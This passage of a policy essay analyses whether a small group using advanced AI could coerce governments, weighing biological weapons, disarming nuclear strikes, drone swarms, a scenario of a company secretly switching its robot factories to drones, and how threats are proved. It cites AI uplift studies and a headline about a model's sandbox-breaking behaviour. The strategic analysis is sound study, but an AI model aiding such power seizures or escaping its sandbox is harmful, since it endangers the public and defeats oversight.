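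The coup argument and the criticisms of it are mostly about using cyber weapons to help a coup, which is different from compelling states by threat. Plotters who command some troops may need an army's communications to fail for only a few hours, so it hardly matters to them if engineers remove all their access the next day. A group without troops has to survive the search that its threat sets off and maintain the threat for as long as it wants obedience. Models like Mythos and Astra therefore do much more to strengthen the case that a small faction could help a coup succeed than the case that it could rule without one.

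## Can biological weapons support a compellent threat?

Engineers can often patch a software flaw within days of finding it, but a new vaccine takes much longer. In *Pathogens as Weapons*, Koblentz (2004) put the usual development time at eight to ten years. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year, and more than a million people died before they were ready. A biological threat might therefore stay dangerous long after the group announced it. Koblentz also accepts that, under the right conditions, a biological attack could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb.

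Biological weapons are frightening mainly because they can be contagious, but contagion is also the main reason they are hard to use as a bargaining tool to make a government obey.

### How a contagious weapon differs from a bomb

Attackers cannot aim a contagious disease or call it back once they release it. Infected people carry it wherever they go, including to countries that have no part in the dispute. Attackers who use bombs can choose the place and time of each strike and decide not to carry out another.

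Schelling recommended harm that stops when the target gives in, but an outbreak continues. If cases double every five days and the government needs 30 days to meet a demand, cases multiply 64-fold in that time and keep rising afterward. Giving in then no longer makes the disaster less likely, so p − a in the compliance condition is close to zero, and the group can bargain with the weapon only before using it.

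The effects of biological weapons are also delayed, variable and hard to predict, according to Koblentz, whereas engineers can calculate what a nuclear explosion will do. A government might not know for days or weeks after a deadline whether the group had carried out its threat. A failed attack might go unnoticed. Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and nobody outside the sect knew until its leaders' trial.

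Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* warns that governments could mistake a natural outbreak for an attack, with a risk of nuclear escalation. A government that had given in to a group's threat might see an unusual cluster of illness as a broken promise and strike back, even if the group had done nothing.

A contagious biological weapon is harder to demonstrate than a nuclear or cyber weapon. A nuclear power can set off a bomb in a desert, and hackers can briefly shut down one system. But a group that released a contagious disease to show it was serious might cause the catastrophe it was threatening. It would have to prove it had the weapon in some other way.

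Finally, the disease could kill the group's members, their families and the people they hoped to rule. That risk could deter the group from using the weapon, an effect called self-deterrence. A government that expects this will estimate p as very low.

Biological weapons that don't spread from person to person avoid some of these problems, since only the people exposed fall ill. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media outlets and Senate offices, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The letters frightened people across the country, but the sender made no demand that anyone could meet. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory.

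### Deterrence, blackmail and secrecy

Political scientists have written much more about whether biological weapons can deter than about whether they can compel. Susan Martin, whose work Koblentz disputes, argues that biological weapons let even small states deter major powers from intervening against them, and that many states will benefit because the weapons are easier to acquire than nuclear ones.

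Koblentz replies that deterrence requires an assured ability to do unacceptable damage, which biological weapons don't provide. Their effects are uncertain, and defences against them exist. A government that knew what was coming could stockpile treatments, immunise the people most at risk and watch for early cases. The attacker therefore needs secrecy to preserve surprise, but a threat has to reveal something.

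A threat can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. In the late 1960s, North Korea reportedly behaved aggressively because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response. The United States didn't know about the weapons and responded forcefully. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a hidden reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, to be fired if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad. Neither Israel nor the United States learned of this until Iraqi officials revealed it in 1995.

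Koblentz thinks the need for surprise makes biological weapons less useful for blackmail too, and quotes Robert Pape's view that military strategies dependent on surprise have "no coercive value". But Pape's reason is that such strategies can't threaten the target with defeat, which is an argument about denial. A group threatening to kill civilians relies on punishment, and it could reveal that it had a weapon while keeping the time and place of an attack secret. Warning would reduce the harm, perhaps greatly, but the remaining harm might still be enough to frighten a government.

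The historical record gives little reason to think biological weapons can support a compellent threat. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900 and one case of large-scale use, by Japan against China in the Second World War. Most programmes after that war belonged to intelligence and security services and concentrated on assassination. Regimes used biological weapons to kill particular opponents in secret, which is brute force rather than compellence.

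Cross and Carus judge biological weapons ineffective as a strategic deterrent because a state would have to announce that it had them and suffer serious political damage for violating the treaty that bans them. That damage matters less to a group that is already openly threatening a government. States also have armies and other weapons, so their reluctance to rely on biological weapons is weak evidence about how a group without those alternatives would act.

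New technology might make biological weapons better suited to compellent threats. Biberman, in *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare*, argues that advances in synthetic biology, AI and nanotechnology solve the problems of precision and delivery that made biological weapons impractical. She expects actors that need a deterrent to reveal that they have such weapons, since only nuclear weapons rival them. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* also argues that technical progress is removing many of the old obstacles. A weapon that harmed only its intended victims would remove much of the self-deterrence problem. But Cross and Carus point out that progress in the life sciences has not yet led more states to start biological weapons programmes, and they regard AI's effect on the threat as "untested and unproven".

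### Would protection free the group to use it?

The best argument against relying on self-deterrence is that the group might protect itself. Koblentz notes that an attacker can prepare for the disease it has chosen, while the defender has to guard against many. A group with exclusive access to advanced AI might develop a vaccine or treatment that nobody else had. Its members could then expect to survive an outbreak, and a government would have less reason to dismiss the threat as suicidal.

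The table applies the compliance condition to this argument, using invented numbers, including a threatened harm of 1,000. It starts with the weapon from the earlier example, which is very destructive but whose threatened use isn't credible.

| | No protection | Protection | Protection, but less trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm after refusal (p) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of harm despite compliance (a) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
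| Expected cost of later demands (f) | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| Demands that succeed | under 10 | under 260 | under 50 |

If protection affects only p, the group can demand 26 times as much. But a group that can safely carry out its threat after a refusal can also do so after the government complies, or use the same threat to demand more. Most of the gain disappears when this is included, as the right-hand column shows. The group still does better than it would with no protection, so the argument partly holds even when the government trusts the group less.

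The force of the threat depends partly on whether the group's own protection works. Koblentz observes that nobody can realistically simulate the effects of a biological weapon without experimenting on huge numbers of people. A group would have the same difficulty testing its vaccine, and a contagious disease can change as it spreads. But members who wrongly believed they were safe might still be willing to use the weapon, so doubts about the vaccine could give the government only limited reassurance.

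Protecting a few people is much easier than protecting a country. In December 2002, as war with Iraq approached, the United States began vaccinating people against a disease it feared Iraq might use. By late 2003 it had vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and military health workers, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it had aimed for. A small, disciplined group could probably vaccinate all its members, but it could hardly vaccinate the tax officials, engineers and farmers it would need afterwards without telling them why.

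A group immune to its own disease would still need other people to supply food and electricity. If it planned to rule through an existing government, it would also need working ministries, and a severe pandemic would empty them of staff. The group would depend less on people if machines could do most of the work, but a group that controlled that many machines would no longer be relying on threats alone.

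Defections are a further danger to the group. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a major Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, went to the United States in 1992, and Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995. A defector from a small group could give the government the vaccine and the names of everyone involved. The government could then copy the vaccine and, given enough time to produce it, remove most of the threat.

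A larger group is more likely to be betrayed by one of its members. If each member has an independent 2% chance of informing the authorities in a given year, the chance of betrayal that year is about 33% for a group of 20 and about 98% for a group of 200. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. AI that replaced most of the scientists would therefore make secrecy easier, but vaccinating relatives and friends would increase the number of people who knew.

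### What AI can contribute so far

The best experimental evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelling the work of producing a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off.

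Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance. Those with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

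So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so finishing the tasks would not have shown that a participant could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were novices and the models are now more than a year old, whereas a company's leaders could employ experts and use newer systems.

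Anthropic's judgments cover newer models but rest on its own evaluations. Under its thresholds for chemical and biological risk, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic described its CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models. It treated Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

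The definition of CB-2 has also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Its models may already give significant help without meeting the new definition. A model that falls short of CB-2 could still be useful to a group that has some experts of its own.

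Safeguards on public models offer some protection against outsiders. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the public version of Anthropic's newest model, blocks most biology research tasks, while vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked trained scientists who were using its models in ways that could support weapons development. But the people who run an AI company can switch its filters off, as Anthropic did for the contractors' chats.

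This evidence gives more reason to worry about skilled insiders than about the beginners in the trial. It does not show that AI has given a small group a working biological weapon, let alone one its owners could reliably protect themselves from.

### Ruling, extortion or destruction

A contagious weapon best suits people who only want destruction. They don't need to make a believable promise, they don't care that the outbreak can't be stopped, and secrecy helps them. Cross and Carus think that only an apocalyptic group would want to cause a pandemic, and report that exhaustive searches have found no such group today. If one existed, a government would have little to offer it.

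Extortion is possible, since a government might pay a modest sum to avoid even a small chance of mass death. But, as with hidden access to computer networks, the government couldn't be sure that the group had given up the weapon after being paid.

The group has a better chance of deterring a raid than of compelling a state. Police who stormed its laboratory might cause an accidental release, so the danger would be real even if the group's members were afraid to use the weapon. Schelling called this kind of threat a "threat that leaves something to chance."

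Biological weapons are poorly suited to ruling a country, because the threat to use them becomes less believable as the group gains more to lose. Once its members lived in the capital and depended on the country's food, hospitals and taxes, an outbreak would destroy what they had won.

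## Could AI give a small group a weapon that states cannot answer?

A group that wants to rule by threat needs a weapon that engineers can't defeat with a patch and that wouldn't wreck the country it hopes to govern. Nobody is known to have such a weapon, but several writers on AI expect advanced systems to invent weapons that would let their owner dominate every rival. Nearly all of these writers have a state in mind as the owner, usually the United States or China. A small group without a state's factories and armed forces would find most of these weapons much harder to obtain, even if AI could design them.

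### From world domination to two levels of superiority

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) takes its definition of a decisive strategic advantage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in 2014 as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". His definition doesn't depend on any particular weapon.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to a race between the United States and China in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects his main claims. He thought a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly. In his view, the country in the lead would have superhuman hackers and billions of drones, and could destroy the military power of even a nuclear-armed rival without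 heavy losses.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. Such a state might have advanced drones, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel the nuclear deterrent too, leaving rivals at the mercy of the state that held it.

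Only a strategic monopoly would let its owner order a nuclear power to surrender. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far stronger conventional forces, but it has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Moscow cares about most, because Moscow can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

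Whether anyone could get a strategic monopoly is uncertain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the winner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require meeting a set of demanding technical conditions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of the lead also matters, because very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that had only today's systems, but not one whose AI was only slightly behind. They also doubt that AI companies can yet stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models, so a large lead might not last.

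### Finding every submarine and launcher

A nuclear power deters attack with forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, called its second-strike capability. An attacker could try to destroy those forces, shoot down the missiles they fire, or stop the order to fire from reaching them.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could make this possible. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford a dense network of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Other satellites would search with pulses of light, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. The radar satellites could also look for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles.

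Winter-Levy and Lalwani think submarines will remain very hard to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Even without advanced AI, a defender can make the search harder by playing recordings of submarines underwater, hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster. Lalwani also cites Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation, who argues that AI could improve deception enough to offset advances in surveillance.

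Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy all of the Soviet Union's nuclear forces at once.

An attacker has to find nearly everything, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and that an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99 to the 110th power, or about 33%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

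A real attacker's errors wouldn't be independent, since one unexpected kind of decoy could hide dozens of launchers. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the strike to discover such errors beforehand. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake the country on an AI system's report that it had located every Chinese warhead.

Some strategists set a lower standard. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Most academics who study deterrence reply that even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States, so destroying the other nine-tenths would not be a victory. How much damage a government would accept is a political judgment that better sensors can't settle.

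### Stopping the missiles, or the order to fire them

A country with good enough missile defences would not need to destroy every enemy weapon. Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. At present the economics favour the side firing the missiles; in Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defence would have the advantage.

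Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, administration and sales take 21–22%, and making and launching their products takes 31–51%. If AI made research, administration and sales free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, they would also have to reduce production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

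Pimpale argues that production costs could fall a lot, even without better robots, because they include engineers' salaries and overpriced components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He may be right about specialised components that companies make in small numbers, but nobody has yet tested the forecast of a tenfold cut in costs across the whole military.

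Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a defence against hundreds of missiles must track objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. The attacker can also use decoys, which are usually much cheaper than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defence could miss a weapon that came by another route. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a state could smuggle a small bomb into an enemy's territory before a war.

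Disrupting nuclear command would require much less hardware. Winter-Levy thinks AI could most plausibly weaken nuclear deterrence through cyberattacks on the networks that warn of an attack and transmit orders. These cyberattacks might delay retaliation long enough for other weapons to destroy the missiles. But the American system has more than 150 parts, some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and an intruder has no safe way to test malware on the real networks. Pimpale also thinks an outright hack of the warning systems is unlikely, though AI could help an attacker confuse or delay them.

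Cutting a government off from its submarines doesn't guarantee that they won't retaliate either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

A threat to blind a nuclear force could also backfire. Horowitz (2026) argues that states with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. A group that claimed it could disable a country's retaliation might therefore make that country's forces more dangerous without making its government more likely to comply.

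### Drone swarms and weapons nobody has imagined

Swarms of tiny drones would be better suited to compellence than most of these weapons. They could threaten the particular ministers and generals who decide whether to give in, while leaving the city around them intact. A group could apply the limited, reversible pressure that Schelling recommended by using a few drones, pausing to see whether the government complied, and then using more or stopping.

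A small group would have difficulty getting enough of these weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a sceptical view, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If robotics keeps progressing slowly, a lead in software won't quickly become a lead in drones. Work at RAND also suggests that numbers will still matter. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) reports advice that the US military use AI to exploit mass, as well as deception and cyber resilience.

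Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn of "unknown unknowns", weapons that people today can't foresee. This possibility is hard to argue against. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, says that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer might discover. A country that made such a discovery would also try to keep it secret.

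Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent methods nobody can anticipate, but he expects physical limits to remain. Geist goes further and argues that some of the problems in a disarming strike may be impossible to solve with any amount of computation. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would claim that. Nobody can put a reliable probability on an unknown weapon. But if it is a physical object, somebody still has to build and test it, and a government might find an equally unexpected defence.

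Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. That conquest suggests that a small group would need an army as well as better weapons. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with only a few hundred Spanish soldiers. Their weapons mattered a great deal, but he took the Aztec capital two years later with the help of tens of thousands of local allies who wanted the empire to fall.

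### What a group needs that a state already has

The argument over second-strike forces is mostly about whether one country could disarm another, so it is less relevant to a group living in the country it threatens. A president can't credibly threaten a nuclear strike on his own capital to deter plotters based there. Submarines and missiles that would survive a first strike therefore protect a government much less from its own citizens than from other nuclear powers.

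A domestic group could thus aim for less than a strategic monopoly. It would need a weapon that its own country's police and army couldn't find, block or outlast. If it then demanded obedience from foreign nuclear powers, it would face all the obstacles Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe. Even for domestic use, the group would still have to turn a computer design into a usable weapon.

| Stage | Hacking tools | Thousands of tiny drones | Disarming a nuclear power |
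|---|---|---|---|
| Design | AI and computers | AI, computers and prototypes | The same, for many different systems |
| Testing | Simulated networks | Test flights | No full test is possible |
| Manufacture | Almost none | Factories, with workers or robots | Satellites, sensors and weapons on a national scale |
| Concealment | Possible until defenders find the intrusion | Hard for a factory, easier for a finished stock | Almost impossible |
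| Delivery | Computer networks | Launch sites near the targets | Strikes on every target almost at once |
| Surviving the response | Keeping the operators and their computers hidden | Keeping enough drones and a way to control them | Withstanding any missile that escapes |

AI helps most with design, particularly when a computer can check the answer cheaply. Generous and colleagues imagine half a dozen mathematicians looking for a better way to factor large numbers, which could break some codes. One promising idea might cost a million dollars in salaries, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Thousands of such attempts can be worthwhile even if each is much less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea. A new aircraft or sensor is harder to test this way, because a simulation's accuracy is limited by what its makers know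 about the real conditions.

A state's advantage over a small group is greatest in manufacturing. Pimpale's whole argument is about "megaprojects", including tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and he expects a superpower to build them. No small group could put those interceptors into space secretly. Winter-Levy notes that rivals would see this sort of construction and have time to respond. They might not notice if a country got much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected. A small group could also hide that kind of advance, but knowing where a country keeps its missiles is of little use without weapons that can reach them.

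### The company with a secret drone army

In its scenario of a company's secret drone force, Forethought tries to explain how a few people might overcome the problem of manufacturing weapons. The company's AI first automates AI research, then other office work and finally physical work, replacing all the employees. The AI invents years' worth of technology in months. The company uses trillions of dollars in revenue and investment to build factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up this monopoly, the chief executive tells the robots to make drones.

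The company's factories and robot workforce would be public knowledge, and their growth is what alarms the government. The company keeps secret only its order to switch production to weapons. The switch would be much easier to conceal than building a private army from nothing, especially with no human workers to report it. To prevent the coup, regulators would have to monitor what the factories could make as well as what they were making.

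Once the executive has the drones, he could show ministers what the swarm can do and demand their obedience instead of attacking. But by then he would already have an army of machines, and the robots that built the drones might be able to guard buildings and replace striking workers. The group needs a large robot workforce to produce this weapon secretly, so it could not rule by threat much sooner than it could build a robot army.

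That workforce doesn't exist yet. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, a figure that could fall below $1 with large-scale production. It also says that the technology must improve significantly before robots can match people at every physical task.

A group could use human workers without telling them what they were making. A company with a real delivery drone business could order more drones than it needed and change their software later. Forethought also mentions the possibility that a head of state could divert military purchases to a personal guard. These methods reduce the need for robots, but they involve suppliers, accountants and engineers, any of whom might ask questions.

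Even a modest number of drones can reach well-guarded targets by surprise, as Ukraine showed in 2025 when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked military airfields. The attack damaged valuable bombers but left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched, and Russia continued the war. A group using the same approach might kill several ministers before anyone could stop it. To make their successors obey, it would need more drones in reserve and a safe place to launch them from.

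### How much AI has sped up research

For AI to invent years of technology in months, as in Forethought's scenario, research would have to go perhaps ten times faster than it does now. In some fields, AI has already sped up work on particular problems by more than that. Generous and colleagues calculate that at the rate of progress before AI, predicted protein structures would not have become as accurate as they are now until the 2070s. An AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than older methods, and AI has identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, more than a century's worth at the previous rate.

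These are advances in calculation, such as predicting materials and forecasting weather faster, and a group would still have to make the armour and build the aircraft. A whole research programme also speeds up much less than its fastest part. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace, even though it has better access to advanced AI than almost anyone and its work should be unusually easy to speed up, because models can write the code and computers can run many of the experiments. This is a reason to doubt that AI is now making weapons research several times faster, although Anthropic's pace could change as its models improve.

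The delay matters more for physical weapons. Suppose a share s of a project's time goes on thinking and computing, and AI makes that part k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If a ten-year weapons project spends half its time on design and AI makes design ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 years. If AI made design instantaneous, it would still take five. If design took up 80% of the ten years, the tenfold speedup would shorten the project to 2.8 years. AI might eventually save more time than this, since better simulations could reduce the number of physical tests and capable robots could speed up construction. But better design software alone won't produce a new weapon in weeks if the group still has to build factories and test prototypes.

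Slow construction also hurts the government. Generous and colleagues note that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines will take about 11 years to build, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If AI revealed a weakness in such systems, the country might be unable to repair it in time. A group whose weapon was mostly software, or parts it could already buy, would benefit from that delay. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, but cautioned that this might reflect only the current state of the technology.

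## How could a group prove that it has a secret weapon and would use it?

A group that has built a secret weapon must still convince the government it wants to threaten that the weapon exists and works, and that the group would use it. In the compliance condition, p is roughly the chance that the weapon works multiplied by the chance that the group would use it after a refusal. If ministers put both chances at 50%, p is 25%. If they are certain that the weapon works but think there is only a 5% chance that the group would use it, p is 5%.

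### Conceal, claim or demonstrate

States with secret weapons also have to decide how much to reveal. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses "clandestine capabilities", such as many cyber weapons, which may stop working once an opponent learns about them. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but tells nobody about it.

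A weapon can't frighten anyone who doesn't know it exists. If its owner claims to have it but offers no proof, the target may call the claim a bluff, as an American general does in the film. If the owner demonstrates it, the target may develop a countermeasure. In the 1960s the United States kept quiet about how well it could track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told Moscow, the United States needed years to recover part of that ability.

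Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if it isn't unique and the adversary may struggle to counter it. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. It kept the programme secret because nothing could replace it and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying. The United States could get similar intelligence in other ways, and changing the Soviet communications system would have been slow and expensive.

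By these standards, a small group should usually keep its weapon secret. It probably has only one, and if that weapon is software, revealing it may let engineers patch the flaws it uses. A state can hide its best weapon and still frighten people with the rest of its forces, but a group with no other forces has to reveal something or give up on compellence.

*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) describes a partial exception, using a formal model to show how hidden attacks can help to coerce a target that doesn't know about them. The main example is Stuxnet, which led Iranian officials to doubt their own engineers while sanctions made the nuclear programme costly to continue. A government that thinks its project is failing has less reason to put up with sanctions for it. But the more confident the target is that somebody can sabotage it secretly, the less the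 sabotage achieves, because the target stops blaming its own staff. A small group might use this method to get a government to abandon a project that something else was already making expensive, but could hardly use it to make a government hand over power.

### What each kind of proof gives away

A group may be able to show what its weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false details about it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had found a countermeasure. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), a review of Green and Long's article, recommends revealing the capability and concealing the technical data.

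A group could offer four kinds of proof, each of which helps the government in a different way:

| Proof | What it could establish | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Private demonstration | The weapon worked once, in front of a few officials | The type of weapon, and a contact for investigators to trace |
| Limited public strike | The weapon works on a real target, and the group will do some harm | Physical or digital evidence, and any chance of avoiding a public search |
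| Disclosure to trusted experts | How the weapon works and how much damage it could do | Possibly the whole design, if the experts talk |
| Record of past use | The weapon works repeatedly, and the group carries out its threats | Several attacks to study, and time to prepare for the next |

A private demonstration lets a government give in without public humiliation, but the officials who see it have to convince colleagues who didn't. Green and Long describe a similar difficulty in American war games, where participants without the right clearance have to trust that secret capabilities exist and will work. One wargamer called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". Officers may accept unproven weapons in a game, but a cabinet would want better evidence before it surrendered power.

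A public strike convinces more people and shows some willingness to do harm, but a small attack proves little about a large one. Cutting off a town's electricity for an hour doesn't show that the group could cut off a country's for a month. The group also has to prove that it caused the failure. It could do this by announcing the time and place beforehand, but then engineers could watch the attack happen.

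Experts could vouch for a weapon without giving the government its design, provided both sides trusted them. But the group would have to rely on these experts to stay silent even though it might be threatening their families. The experts could also help the government build the same weapon. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate this risk of technology spreading for states with secret capabilities.

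A record of past use would be the most convincing proof, but a new group has none and can get one only by attacking somebody. Without a record, even the group may not know how well its weapon works. Holmes warns that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly, or fail altogether, because nobody has practised with it in realistic conditions.

### How much should one demonstration change a government's mind?

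A government may see a convincing demonstration and still think that the group is probably bluffing. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 threats come from groups with a real weapon, and that 80% of those groups and 4% of bluffers produce a convincing demonstration. The government then sees 80 real demonstrations and 396 fakes, so the chance that any one of them is real is 80 out of 476, or about 17%.

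Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. The odds that the weapon is real start at 1 to 99, and the demonstration multiplies them by 20, to 20 to 99. This raises the government's belief from 1% to 17%, but the odds are still about five to one that the weapon isn't real.

The group may be able to win something even if the government sees only a 17% chance that the weapon is real. Suppose a group with a real weapon has a 50% chance of using it if the government refuses and a 10% chance if the government complies. If the threatened harm is 1,000 and the expected cost of later demands is 10, as in the earlier examples, the most the group can demand is 400 times the probability the government assigns to the weapon being real, minus 10. At 17%, that is 58.

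| Situation | Belief that the weapon is real | Largest demand that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 1% | None |
| One demonstration | 17% | 57 |
| One demonstration, ten times as many bluffers | 2% | None |
| One demonstration, bluffers succeed 20% of the time | 4% | 6 |
| One demonstration, more bluffers and better fakes | 0.4% | None |
| Two independent demonstrations | 80% | 311 |

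AI could make it harder for a group that really has a weapon to prove it, by increasing the number of bluffers and helping them fake test videos, technical documents and instrument readings. Assuming at the start that one in 100 threats is real may already be too high, because none of the nuclear extortion threats in the United States turned out to involve a real bomb.

Other groups may also claim responsibility for a public strike. If the power fails and five unconnected groups say they did it, at most one is telling the truth. A government that can't tell them apart should give each claim no more than a 20% chance, and less if the failure might have been an accident. Giving in to an impostor wouldn't stop the real attacker, so complying with any one group would do little to reduce the danger.

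A group that really has the weapon can answer these doubts by repeating the demonstration, but the second one adds much less evidence if the same trick could have produced both. The government can set a harder test, which a bluffer couldn't prepare a fake for, by choosing a system itself, isolating it from everything important and telling the group when to attack it. But government engineers would record everything the group did, so a group that proved its weapon was real might also show the government how to defend against that weapon.

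### Showing that the group would go through with it

Once ministers accept that the weapon works, they still have to judge whether the group would use it. The group's word is poor evidence, since a bluffer would say the same thing. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes the usual solution, which is to do something whose drawbacks would probably deter a bluffer.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they would carry out a threat. They can sink costs by paying in advance for something like a troop mobilisation, money they won't get back whatever happens later. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to carry out the threat. His example is an audience cost, the political punishment that a leader suffers at home for backing down.

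Even without an army, a small group can support its threat by giving up something it can't get back. It can use up part of its weapon in a demonstration, or its members can reveal their names and give up a normal life. But these signals are less convincing when the prize is large, because a bluffer would also be willing to send them. A bluffer with a 10% chance of winning something worth 1,000 gains on average by giving up anything worth less than 100. People who hope to be handed a country might therefore give up a great deal to support a bluff.

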